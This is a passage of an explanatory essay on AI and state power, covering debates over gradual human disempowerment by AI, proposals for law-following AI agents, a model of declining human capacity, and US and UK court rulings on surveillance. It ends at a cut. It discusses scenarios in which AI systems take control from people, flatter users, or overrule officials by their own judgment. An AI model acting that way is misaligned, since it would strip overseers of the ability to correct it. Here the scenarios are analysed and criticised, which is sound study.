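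| Outcome | Who steers the state | How most people live | Support from the cases so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Fewer people, such as ministers, police chiefs or owners of AI companies | Well or badly, depending on those few | Fairly strong |
| Relative disempowerment | Mostly AI systems, with people formally in charge | Perhaps comfortably, with little influence | Weak |
| Absolute disempowerment | AI systems | Without secure freedoms or necessities | None |

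The cameras, record searches and welfare systems in the earlier sections mostly moved power from citizens to people who run institutions. "AI-tocracy", the study of unrest in China, also describes a government that used AI to keep control. The people in charge did not lose power to the software in any of these cases.

They also kept the ability to stop using these systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible catastrophes, says that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. Delegation alone is not enough, because people routinely delegate decisions and keep the means to change the rules. None of the cases comes close to meeting this standard. Australia ended Robodebt and repaid the money, and American towns have cancelled contracts for license plate readers.

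These cases imply that humans as a whole will lose control only if we also assume that leaders will lose power to the systems they use and that nobody will be able to take it back. The need for willing staff doesn't explain why either would happen. That need limited Nixon's power, and a president with an obedient automated tax service would have had more, at least at first.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the 2025 paper, makes this objection. People would still own the companies and computers after their labour lost its value, so the AI systems' income would go to those owners, and governments could tax it. That would leave a small group very rich and most people dependent on them, but it would not disempower everyone. The author raises a good question about how, specifically, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if they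 had truthful AI advisers warning them about it. The author informally guesses that such a loss of control is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

A ruler can keep formal power while losing actual control. Britain collects its taxes in the name of a king who has no say in tax rates or spending. A president who approved whatever an AI system drafted could end up in a similar position, especially if the system served the interests of the state as an institution rather than those of its current leader. But English kings lost their power partly through force. Parliament's side fought and beheaded Charles I, and a later king, James II, fled from an invading army. The example therefore also fits the more familiar fear of a violent takeover.

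Another answer is that competition could force leaders to give up control they would prefer to keep. A general who waits for human approval may lose to one who does not. The strength of this pressure would depend on how many rivals there are and whether they can make and verify agreements. The critic thinks a handful of states and companies could do so. Nuclear arms control gives this view some support, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits, though only after building tens of thousands of warheads.

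The notes also give a stronger version of the hypothesis than the one they criticise. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, and people come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People who profit from handing decisions to AI adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Anyone who objects uses AI less, so the objectors' share of the economy shrinks. No step is absurd, but the scenario would only happen if most people in power ignored good evidence for years, against their own interests.

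On balance, the cases are much stronger evidence that AI will concentrate power among a few people than that everyone will lose it. The first outcome could still lead to the second. If a few people controlled a heavily automated state and made a serious mistake about their AI systems, nobody like Walters would be in a position to stop them.

The critic also asks whether handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI system that reliably served their interests might govern better than they do. Someone who cared only about results could accept this. But somebody must still be able to tell whether the system is serving those interests and replace it if it isn't, and under the hypothesis, people would lose the influence they need to do that.

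### Resistance and adaptation

People may resist disempowerment. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the 2025 paper describes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it. Workers strike, voters reject candidates, and countries with different laws adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička's historical examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. A society that slid towards disempowerment without serious conflict would be very unusual.

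This is a fair criticism of the forecast that the process would be smooth and worldwide, but a weaker reason to expect people to win. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also consider protest, and argue that a state with AI could predict and stop it. The Chinese study gives that argument some indirect support, but the towns that dropped plate readers show that people can still resist effectively where they can vote.

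Institutions can also adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by the models' abilities. They see institutions as an important source of stability, but also as needing serious reform. If change takes decades, legislators will have time to notice which restraints are disappearing and replace them.

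Slow change would help, but an office does not need advanced AI to remove a restraint. Robodebt did so with simple division. An office can also move fast when it expects to save money. A step that slows an office down may also protect people. For example, a caseworker who must approve each decision is a bottleneck for the manager but also protects the claimant. Kapoor and colleagues say that finding a bottleneck should start an analysis, for example of whether drug trials could be made faster and more efficient. For a public office, the analysis would have to include what the delay prevents as well as the problems it causes.

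In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compare language models to markets and bureaucracies, which organise relations among people. They reject the idea that even human-level AI promises a truly "post-human bureaucracy". They may be right that some people will always be involved, but the practical limit discussed here depends greatly on whether there are 10,000 of them or ten, and on whether they can see enough to know when to object.

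### AI that helps citizens

AI can also strengthen the people who watch the government. An ombudsman who could read only 5% of complaints may soon be able to read all of them. A claimant can ask a model whether an official letter applies the law correctly, and a reporter can search a million pages of contracts. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with faster decision-making.

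These gains are real, but they depend on access to records. The Hong Kong police can search for a resident's face, but the resident cannot search the police's log of face searches, however good their AI model is. Laws that make officials publish their rules, contracts and error rates would therefore do more to reduce this imbalance than giving the public better models. An ombudsman who finds an agency's mistakes also needs the power to make the agency correct them.

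### Software that refuses

If officials' refusals were valuable, engineers could try to build refusal into the software that replaces those officials. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents able to do computer-based work as competently as human experts be designed to obey human laws. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies the idea to the state. It argues that before a government gives AI agents public power, it should verify that they will obey the law even when told not to.

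Such an agent might have refused, as Walters did, because it recognised that selecting taxpayers for their politics was an abuse of the tax service's powers. It might even be more dependable than a person, because it has no career to lose and no family to threaten.

Leipzig is a harder case because the march was illegal under East German law, so an agent that strictly followed the law might have helped to break it up. The commanders who held back acted out of judgement or fear, and an agent built only to obey the law would have neither. Where the law is oppressive, or a government can easily change it, law-following software protects people much less than reluctant police officers do.

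Unclear law is a further problem. Robodebt was unlawful throughout, but the government did not concede this for four years. An AI agent running the scheme would have had to judge for itself whether income averaging was lawful, and act on that judgment against the department's assurances. Some people would welcome that, but others would reasonably object that nobody had given software the authority to overrule a minister.

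Copies of one model also tend to behave alike, so a thousand of them act more like one official than like a thousand. If the model refuses an illegal order, it will probably refuse everywhere, which is a stronger check than any human workforce provides. If it complies, no colleague will object. Whoever can retrain or replace the model then holds the power that used to be spread across the staff. A government could limit this by using models from several independent suppliers and requiring outside approval for changes to them.

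In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines the proposal's legal foundations and technical constraints, and identifies its main innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. O'Keefe and colleagues call their article only a first step. A year later, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) still described the technology cautiously as "plausibly desirable".

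### A model of declining human capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate how quickly people could lose control. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slower dangers. Sahoo expects AI systems that compete for attention to make it worse. Governments would then hand more decisions to AI in order to react faster, and their own experts would leave or lose their skills. The values built into the systems would stay fixed while people's values changed. The central equation, in slightly simpler notation, is:

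C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − αU(t))

C is people's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations in year t. D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and U is 1 if people leave their capacity unused that year and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets the rates of decline, δ and α, at 8% and 9% a year. If people delegate every decision and never use their capacity, C falls by 17% a year, to about 6% of its starting level after 15 years and 2% after 20.

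Sahoo estimates that the point of no return arrives in 15 to 20 years, or in eight to 50 years with other rates, and takes its arrival in every scenario as a sign that the result is robust. But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can only fall or stay the same, and continued delegation at any positive rate eventually reaches that point. The paper also reports that a full set of reforms would let capacity recover, which this equation could not produce.

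The dates deserve no weight because the evidence for the numbers behind them is poor. One source for the rate at which unused skills decay is an article titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". A test of the theory on American budgets contains the claim that $150 billion of spending on prevention was about 86% of all federal spending in 2007, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so the true share was roughly 5%.

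Some of the ideas are still useful. An office that never practises making decisions will probably get worse at it, and Sahoo recommends reserving some decisions for people partly to maintain the skill. Sahoo also warns that an appeals process that almost never overturns a decision can reassure the public and make it easier to delegate more.

### What would count for or against the hypothesis

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts and security forces, and how well democratic controls still affect outcomes. Most of these would also change if power merely moved to a smaller group of people. Other observations would better distinguish that shift from gradual disempowerment.

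These would count in favour of a general loss of human control:

- A minister orders an office to stop using an AI system, and the office cannot comply because nobody there can do the work.
- Leaders repeatedly follow AI recommendations that damage their own interests as well as the public's, and cannot explain why.
- Governments that come to rely on taxes from AI companies respond less to voters than similar governments that still tax wages, and their leaders also lose influence over policy.

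These would count against it:

- Governments that automate heavily still lose elections, obey courts and withdraw faulty systems within months.
- Rival states agree to keep people in charge of certain decisions, and inspections show that they do.
- Offices with few staff catch and correct errors at least as often as they did before.

Sahoo suggests counting how often people challenge AI recommendations, but a drop in challenges could mean either that the system has improved or that people have given up. Auditors could tell which by planting errors and checking whether people challenge them, as they could with human reviewers.

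An auditor could also count how many people would have to cooperate before a government could do a particular thing, such as stop 100,000 benefit payments or search every camera for one face. Suppressing the Leipzig protests in 1989 would have required thousands. Publishing the count each year would show whether this practical limit on the government was shrinking.

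## How courts apply old rulings to new surveillance

When technology removes a practical limit on surveillance, a court may be able to replace it with a legal one. Premise 4 of the incremental argument, that the authority claims no new legal power, gives courts a reason not to intervene. The premise is often literally true, because police usually rely on a decades-old statute or ruling when they start using a new tool. But the judges who made the old ruling were thinking about the tools of their time. If a new tool fits the ruling's wording but does far more than those tools did, police can gain a lot of power without asking for it. American courts have debated this at length in cases about police searches.

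### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" (effects are belongings) against unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. To search for evidence of a crime, police generally need a warrant from a judge or magistrate, who must agree that there is good reason to expect evidence in a particular place. If police search illegally, a court may exclude what they found from the trial.

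If a court decides that what police did was not a "search", the Fourth Amendment does not apply. Police can then do the same thing to anyone, as often as they like and for no reason, unless another law prohibits it.

Judges used to ask mainly whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. That changed with *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a phone booth to record a man placing illegal bets. The agents never entered the booth, but the Supreme Court held that they had conducted a search. Under the test from the case, police conduct a search if they intrude on a person's "reasonable expectation of privacy", which means that the person expects to keep something private and society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

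The Court soon limited the test. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) it held that a bank customer could not expect privacy in cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given them to the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials. Under this third-party doctrine, people who share information with a company take the risk that the company will pass it to the government.

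### From one suspect's calls to nearly everyone's

In March 1976 a man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore and then began making threatening calls to her. During one call he told her to step onto her porch, and she saw the robber's car drive slowly past. Police traced the car to Michael Lee Smith. At their request, and without a warrant, the phone company installed a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialled on a line but not the conversations. It recorded a call from Smith's home to McDonough's the same day. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that installing and using the pen register was not a search.

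The police had one suspect and a victim in possible danger, so the result is easy to accept. Thirty years later, the US government used the same ruling to justify collecting phone records in bulk. From 2006, a court that oversees intelligence work and mostly meets in secret allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to obtain phone companies' records of which numbers called each other, when, and for how long. The agency kept them for five years. The public learned of this in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

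Claire Eagan, a judge on the secret court, defended the collection that August. She reasoned that if one person has no Fourth Amendment interest in such records, grouping many people together cannot create one. Her reasoning is close to the argument about the heap. If one record does not matter and adding another never makes a difference, then the records of a whole country do not matter either.

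The NSA looked at only a small part of what it collected. An analyst had to start from a phone number with a suspected link to terrorism, and the agency used fewer than 300 such numbers in 2012. But the analyst could then follow contacts for three steps. If each number was connected to 100 others, with no overlap, one starting number led to a million numbers (100 × 100 × 100) at the third step.

Two federal trial judges reached opposite conclusions about the programme within 11 days. On 16 December 2013, in *Klayman v. Obama*, Richard Leon found that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment. Leon thought *Smith* did not apply, because the police in that case had briefly logged one man's calls, whereas the NSA was building a five-year archive with the phone companies' daily help. He also noted that people had come to use phones for far more of their lives.

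On 27 December, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, William Pauley dismissed a similar challenge by the American Civil Liberties Union. He acknowledged that the government was collecting a "breathtaking" amount of information, but held that the amount could not turn unprotected records into protected ones. He also thought only the Supreme Court could abandon *Smith*.

Pauley's view of a trial judge's role is reasonable, but Leon made the better comparison. The programme differed from the pen register on all four questions about a system's character. It affected nearly everyone, though officials told reporters in 2014 that the growth of mobile phones had cut its reach to under a third of calls. Analysts could look up who was connected to whom across the country, and were no longer limited by the effort of requesting each suspect's records from a phone company.

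No higher court settled the constitutional question while the programme ran. In May 2015 an appeals court in New York overturned Pauley's decision on a different ground, holding that Congress had never authorised bulk collection. Congress ended it by statute the next month. That August another appeals court set aside Leon's order because Klayman had not shown that the NSA held his own records. For nine years officials had claimed to be using an existing power that, according to the New York court, they did not have. Premise 4 can be false even when the officials who rely on it have a court's approval.

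### From a beeper to a phone

The Supreme Court has been more willing to distinguish its old rulings in cases about tracking people's movements. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and followed the car that carried it from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Court held that this was not a search, because anyone on a public road can see where a car is going. The defendant had warned that such a ruling would allow police to watch any citizen around the clock. The Court replied that "different constitutional principles" might apply if police adopted dragnet practices.

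*United States v. Jones* (2012) concerned a GPS device that police used to track a car for 28 days, the operation whose cost Bankston and Soltani estimated. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. Five reached that conclusion because officers had physically attached the device to the car, but an overlapping group of five thought that tracking someone for that long itself invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. Samuel Alito wrote for four of them that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Police had rarely followed anyone for a month because it cost too much.

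In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court considered whether police could search an arrested person's phone without a warrant, as they could search a wallet. The government argued that the two searches were materially indistinguishable. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a unanimous Court, replied that this was like saying a ride on horseback is materially indistinguishable from a flight to the moon. He wrote that phones differ from other things people carry in both quantity and quality. They therefore differ in both degree and kind, as Adler thought things could.

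*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) was closer, at five to four. Police investigating robberies of electronics shops had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, about 101 points a day, without a warrant. Roberts, writing for the majority, refused to apply the third-party doctrine because people need a phone to take part in modern life and cannot use one without producing such records. He added that police could look back at the movements of anyone with a phone, including people they had no reason to suspect at the time. Roberts called the ruling narrow. He left open whether police needed a warrant for less than seven days of records and did not question "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras".

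### The geofence ruling

On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court considered a search without a named suspect. In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Camera footage and witness accounts suggested that he had been talking on a phone, but police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to disclose whose phones were inside a marked area at a certain time.

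The company was Google, whose Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes if the user had switched it on. The circle around the credit union had a radius of 150 metres, so it covered about seven hectares, including a church. The search had three steps:

1. Google gave police anonymous location data for the 19 users inside the circle in the half hour before and after the robbery.
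2. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, both inside and outside the circle.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The warrants left much to the company's discretion. In one case, the magistrate's warrant would have let officers obtain further data and account details on all 19 users. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that the officers first asked for exactly that, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

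The Court held, six to three, that obtaining the data was a search. Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, found that nearly everything that mattered in *Carpenter* applied more strongly here. Location History was accurate to about 20 metres, while the records in *Carpenter* placed a phone only within an area of up to four square miles. Location History also recorded up to 720 positions a day and could estimate which floor of a building a phone was on. Police could use it to find out who had been at a crime scene, a protest or a private house without having decided beforehand to watch it.

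The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to share this information, and that only about a third of Google's account holders had switched the service on. Kagan replied that Google prompted users repeatedly and told owners of Android phones that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google didn't disclose in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record them. Using nearly anything on a smartphone, including email and photographs, requires a similar choice. If each choice gave up constitutional protection, very little on a phone would still be protected.

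The justices left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie will probably gain nothing either way, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), because courts usually admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant later proves defective. The ruling came ten years after Google received its first geofence warrant. In July 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' own devices, so it says it can no longer answer such warrants. The decision still matters for other companies. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose apps collect customers' precise locations.

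### Whether two hours is too little to matter

The government also proposed something like a grace period, arguing that *Carpenter* had involved at least a week of records and that two hours of someone's movements reveal much less. Kagan answered that two hours can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that the Court had never treated the Fourth Amendment as applying only when an intrusion "goes too far". Police who open a front door slightly and see only a rug have still searched the house, and the recordings in *Katz* lasted just 18 minutes.

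This is a little inconsistent with the rest of the opinion, because Kagan's main reason for protecting Location History was the power of the entire database. The opinion calls it a "virtual panopticon", after a prison design in which one guard could watch every inmate. So whether a court protects a database depends heavily on the scale of the surveillance, but not on how much data police take from it.

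The two positions are compatible if the threshold applies to the tool. As location records become more detailed, they reach a point where police can reconstruct almost anyone's life, and after that every part of the database is protected. This is what Adler calls a superficial difference in kind. Applying the threshold to the tool, as the Court does, is also more practical than a grace period because nobody has to decide which hour turns acceptable tracking into a search. Kagan raised this problem when she asked whether, under a six-hour limit, police could request the records from 6 a.m. to noon and then those from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

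Judges still have to decide how powerful a surveillance technology must be before its use counts as a search. The beeper in *Knotts* was below that threshold, and Location History is above it. Most public cameras fall in between, and the opinion gives little guidance on where.

### Gorsuch's question, and the dissents

Neil Gorsuch agreed that police had searched but rejected Kagan's reasoning. He asked why following someone digitally for an hour or two invades a reasonable expectation of privacy when an officer could tail the same person for just as long without a warrant. His question is a version of premise 2 of the incremental argument, and it is hard to dismiss because police learned little from Chatrie's two hours of data that a competent tail would not have given them.

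The best answer is that an officer has to choose whom to tail beforehand, so no police force could have followed 19 strangers towards a robbery that nobody expected. But this answer is about what the database lets police do to people in general, so it won't convince someone who thinks the Fourth Amendment protects each person only from what police actually did to them.

Gorsuch would drop the *Katz* test, which in his view has no basis in the Constitution's text and leaves judges to guess what society expects. He would instead ask whether the data belonged to Chatrie. Google's terms called it "your" information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Many states treat computer data as property. Chatrie could store a diary of his travels with Google and still own it, just as a driver who gives car keys to a valet still owns the car. By this reasoning, the data was one of his "effects",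 and police had searched it.

This approach firmly protects emails and diaries, however little of them police read. It would probably protect people less from public cameras, since pedestrians do not own the footage that police record of them. AEI's *Flock Camera Systems May Face a Constitutional Reckoning* extends the older concepts to plate readers by arguing that the state forces drivers to display a number and then searches by analysing that number to identify the car. On this argument, premise 1 fails too, because the analysis is itself the search.

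Alito dissented, arguing that two hours of tracking around a public building differed from a month of tracking, and that Chatrie had agreed to share the data. Alito reasoned that a customer could not have objected if a grand jury had demanded a travel agency's record of the customer's trips. Alito also thought that the Court should not have taken a case about an obsolete method when its ruling would not change the result, and that legislatures should lead in regulating new technology. Clarence Thomas joined only the part of the dissent about taking the case.

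Alito's most difficult question for the majority concerns bank records, which police can still get without a warrant under *Miller*. Card payments can show which clinic people visit and which causes they support, and a bank card is about as hard to live without as a phone. Kagan, relying on *Carpenter*, answered that a phone's location reveals far more than bank records do, and that people do not truly share it with a company. Her answer is easier to accept for the cheques and deposit slips in *Miller* than for today's card payments. Alito also asked about Amazon purchases and Google searches. Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* and thought the Court was right to hear the case, but dissented because Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

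### Kerr's equilibrium-adjustment theory

Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, has a theory that makes sense of many of these rulings. In a 2011 Harvard Law Review article, he argued that courts try to preserve a balance between police power and public freedom. Under this theory, which he called equilibrium-adjustment, courts tighten the rules on police when a new technology makes it much easier to gather evidence, and loosen them when it makes crime much easier to commit or hide.

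The theory covers rulings that loosen the rules for police as well as rulings that tighten them. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed police to search cars without a warrant if they had good reason, partly because a car could be driven away before they got one. Kerr has defended the third-party doctrine on similar grounds. Without a telephone, Smith would have had to go to McDonough's house to threaten her, and police could have watched him do it. Letting them see the numbers he dialled made up for what they could no longer observe. In 2001, by contrast, the Court tightened the rules by requiring police to get a warrant before pointing a heat sensor at a house.

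If Kerr is right, premise 4 misses the main issue. When police become much more powerful and the legal rule stays the same, the balance between police power and privacy changes. A court that wants to keep the old balance has to change the rule. Kagan did roughly this when she cited an earlier promise to preserve the privacy that existed when the country adopted the Fourth Amendment.

David Sklansky, another law professor, objected in 2015 to solving privacy problems by appealing to the past, including by trying to preserve the amount of privacy people used to have. It is hard to choose which year's balance between privacy and police power to restore. American cities had no professional police forces in 1791, so restoring the balance of that year would rule out much ordinary policing, while using the balance of 2015 would allow many of the disputed tools. Judges also have no good way to measure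 how technology has changed the balance, since phones reveal where suspects have been but also let them encrypt their messages. The old balance may also have been bad. If police once failed to catch most fraudsters, it is not obvious that a court should keep it that way.

These criticisms are strong against the theory as a precise instruction, but weaker against it as a way of noticing that something has changed. A judge doesn't need to measure the balance exactly to see that searching every phone near a crime scene gives police a power they did not have before.

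### Plate readers after the ruling

Courts had mostly approved plate readers before June 2026, sometimes uneasily. In 2025 a federal judge in Ohio called the issue "close and difficult" in *United States v. Sturdivant*. According to the case note *N.D.Ohio*, the judge thought such systems pointed toward surveillance "different in kind" from ordinary security cameras. But the judge ruled that no search had occurred, because on the evidence in that case police were not yet running a dragnet.

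In January 2026, a Virginia judge reached a similar result in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, but agreed that the result could be different as cameras became more numerous and capable. The table includes this case alongside others, and its figure for Norfolk comes from the plaintiffs' lawsuit, as reported by NBC News.

| Case | What police obtained or recorded | Search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | 127 days of phone records, about 101 points a day | Yes |
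| *Schmidt*, January 2026 | 526 sightings of one plaintiff's car in about four months | No |
| *Chatrie*, June 2026 | Two hours of phone records, a point about every two minutes | Yes |
| *United States v. Riley*, California, September 2026 | Four photographs from each of two cities | No |
| *United States v. Kyle*, Oklahoma, October 2026 | More than 50 sightings in a month | Yes |

In the California case, police investigating two kidnappings had searched for the suspect's cars. The court held that eight photographs could not reveal the suspect's complete routes or private life, as Kerr describes in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026). It was the first ruling on Flock cameras after *Chatrie* that Kerr knew of. Despite its name, the case is unrelated to the 2014 ruling about phones.

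In Oklahoma, a sheriff's deputy saw Melisa Kyle's car change lanes without signalling. Because it had a California plate, he looked it up in Flock's national database and found that it had travelled widely in the past month. He stopped Kyle, searched Flock again, asked about her trips and then searched the car. It contained 91 pounds of methamphetamine, according to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Judge Sara Hill excluded the evidence on 1 October, relying heavily on *Chatrie*. Hill accepted that Flock records movements in less detail than a phone does, but thought it unconstitutional for police to log everyone's whereabouts over a long period and consult the log whenever convenient.

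In November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, rejected that reasoning. Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that Lewis saw each reading as a snapshot of a car on a public road, and held that the court "may not speculate" about what Flock might be able to do in future. Lewis was repeating wording from a 2024 ruling that the Norfolk judge had also quoted.

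The main difference between these rulings is that Hill asked what police could do with the network, as Kagan had asked about Location History, while the other judges asked mainly what police had learned about one driver. Timing explains only part of the results, since the Norfolk ruling came before *Chatrie* but the California and Alabama rulings came after it. The number of sightings does not explain them, because Norfolk won even though its network recorded one car about two and a half times as often as Flock recorded Kyle's.

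Judges have evidence only about the present, so refusing to speculate is sound practice. But a court need not speculate about the size of Flock's network, which already reaches nearly every state. If each court considers only the few photographs in its own case, a network can grow for years without any court considering the whole network. This is the weakness of premise 5, the claim that each step is small.

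Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, reads recent federal and state cases as indicating that Flock's cameras are unconstitutional. That seems too strong, because federal judges are divided. Flock points out in *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* that the justices never mentioned plate readers. Its *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) stresses that the cameras take still images at fixed places and do not follow anyone continuously. Both points are accurate, though Flock has an interest in the outcome.

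Appeals courts may soon give clearer answers. The Norfolk case is on appeal. An appeals court in Atlanta heard arguments on 29 July in another case from Lewis's court but had not ruled by mid-September. The State of Georgia and 15 other states (2026) support the government in that case. *Chatrie* has also affected other kinds of search. Smalley reports that in August a federal judge in Mississippi cited it in ruling against tower dumps, in which police obtain records of every phone that connected to a particular mast.

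### Cameras with software that searches

Neither the 2018 exception for security cameras nor the geofence ruling settles whether a camera police already own is still a "conventional" tool once they add AI that can find every man with a red hat in a month of footage. An official could argue that it is, because the camera has not changed, while a critic could respond that the software is a new search tool.

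Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, sides with the critic in *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*. He studies Real-Time Crime Centers, where police combine feeds from cameras and other sensors. Chicago's system links more than 32,000 cameras. Officers use the centres' software to patrol streets by video, search old footage and receive alerts about unusual activity. Ferguson found no federal, state or local law regulating these centres.

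Ferguson argues that older rulings about the lack of privacy in public do not decide the matter, because they assumed a human observer, while video analytics turns everything on the screen into data that police can sort and trace back through time. This leaves the question open, but Ferguson argues that *Jones* and *Carpenter* answer it, because citywide analytics gives police the same power to track people over long periods as the surveillance in those cases.

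Part of the first step relies on Ferguson's doubtful description of recognition as an active search in which the computer compares each object with stored, labelled pictures. Facial recognition and plate readers do compare what they capture with a list, but a model trained to identify bicycles does not normally look up old pictures of them. It applies numerical settings learned from those pictures, somewhat as a person relies on experience. The argument about tracking does not depend on this claim and is stronger without it, especially since *Chatrie*.

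Courts have been inconsistent about cameras without such software. In 2021 an appeals court in Chicago held that police did not conduct a search when they watched a suspect's home for about 18 months with cameras on utility poles. The same year, an appeals court in Virginia ruled eight to seven against Baltimore police, who had hired planes to photograph around 90% of the city for up to 12 hours a day. People appeared only as dots, but police could follow a dot from a crime scene and identify the person with cameras on the ground. The Baltimore ruling is the closer precedent for citywide analytics because the system covered nearly everyone and police could search the footage backwards in time, although the Chicago case involved far more footage of one man.

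Ferguson would prefer legislators to write the rules. They could set a retention period or require a judge's approval for certain searches, whereas a court can usually decide only whether police needed a warrant in the case before it.

### Facial recognition in Wales

British law incorporates the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and requires any interference with it to be in accordance with the law. A British court can therefore accept that police have the power to use a tool and still find that the rules for using it are too loose.

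In August 2020, the Court of Appeal in London decided *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that police had used facial recognition software to scan his face in a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. The force did not need a new statute, because its ordinary common-law powers were enough. But the court ruled for Bridges because the force's policies left officers too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. The force had also failed to investigate properly whether the software was biased by race or sex.

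Bridges also lost his argument that the court should weigh the effect on everyone the cameras scanned. The judges replied that the effect on each person was negligible, and that its weight was not a question of "simple multiplication" by the number of people affected. Eagan had reasoned in much the same way about phone records. The judges' reply is persuasive if the only harm is a brief scan, repeated for each passer-by, but it does not address the power that police gain over a whole city when they can scan everybody.

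The ruling led police to write more detailed policies, and forces then used the technology much more. In December 2025 the government began consulting on a new legal framework for police use of facial recognition. By then, forces had used it live under general powers for about eight years. Opponents challenged the London police in 2026 and lost.

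## Using precedents to make AI policy

Legislators and officials reason from earlier cases much as judges do. They find something similar that people already accept and treat the new case the same way. This saves work, because no parliament could write a new law for every product. In AI policy, they mostly argue that existing law already covers the new use, that earlier technologies turned out fine, or that the new system adds little to what exists. Any of these arguments can be right, but only if whatever made the earlier case acceptable still works.

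### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought publicly over the claim that existing law is enough. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms let the agencies analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

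The Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy required "any lawful use" language in all contracts for AI services (Defense One, 2026). Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told the press that a company cannot sell AI to the department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things" (Fortune, 2026).

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said is illegal, according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. If he is right about the law, Anthropic was insisting on a clause that the law had already made unnecessary.

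In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that the law permits too much government surveillance. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but Amodei said AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". Insofar as this is legal, he wrote, it is only because the law has not been updated to account for AI.

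Both men could be right, because they may have meant different things by surveillance. Tapping a citizen's phone without a warrant is generally illegal, but buying a file on that citizen from a data broker, a firm that collects and sells personal records, may not legally count as surveillance. According to The Spokesman-Review, a 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found that agencies regarded purchased data as "publicly available information" that they could analyse without a warrant. A promise to obey the law is therefore little guide to what the department might do with such data.

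### What the military had already bought

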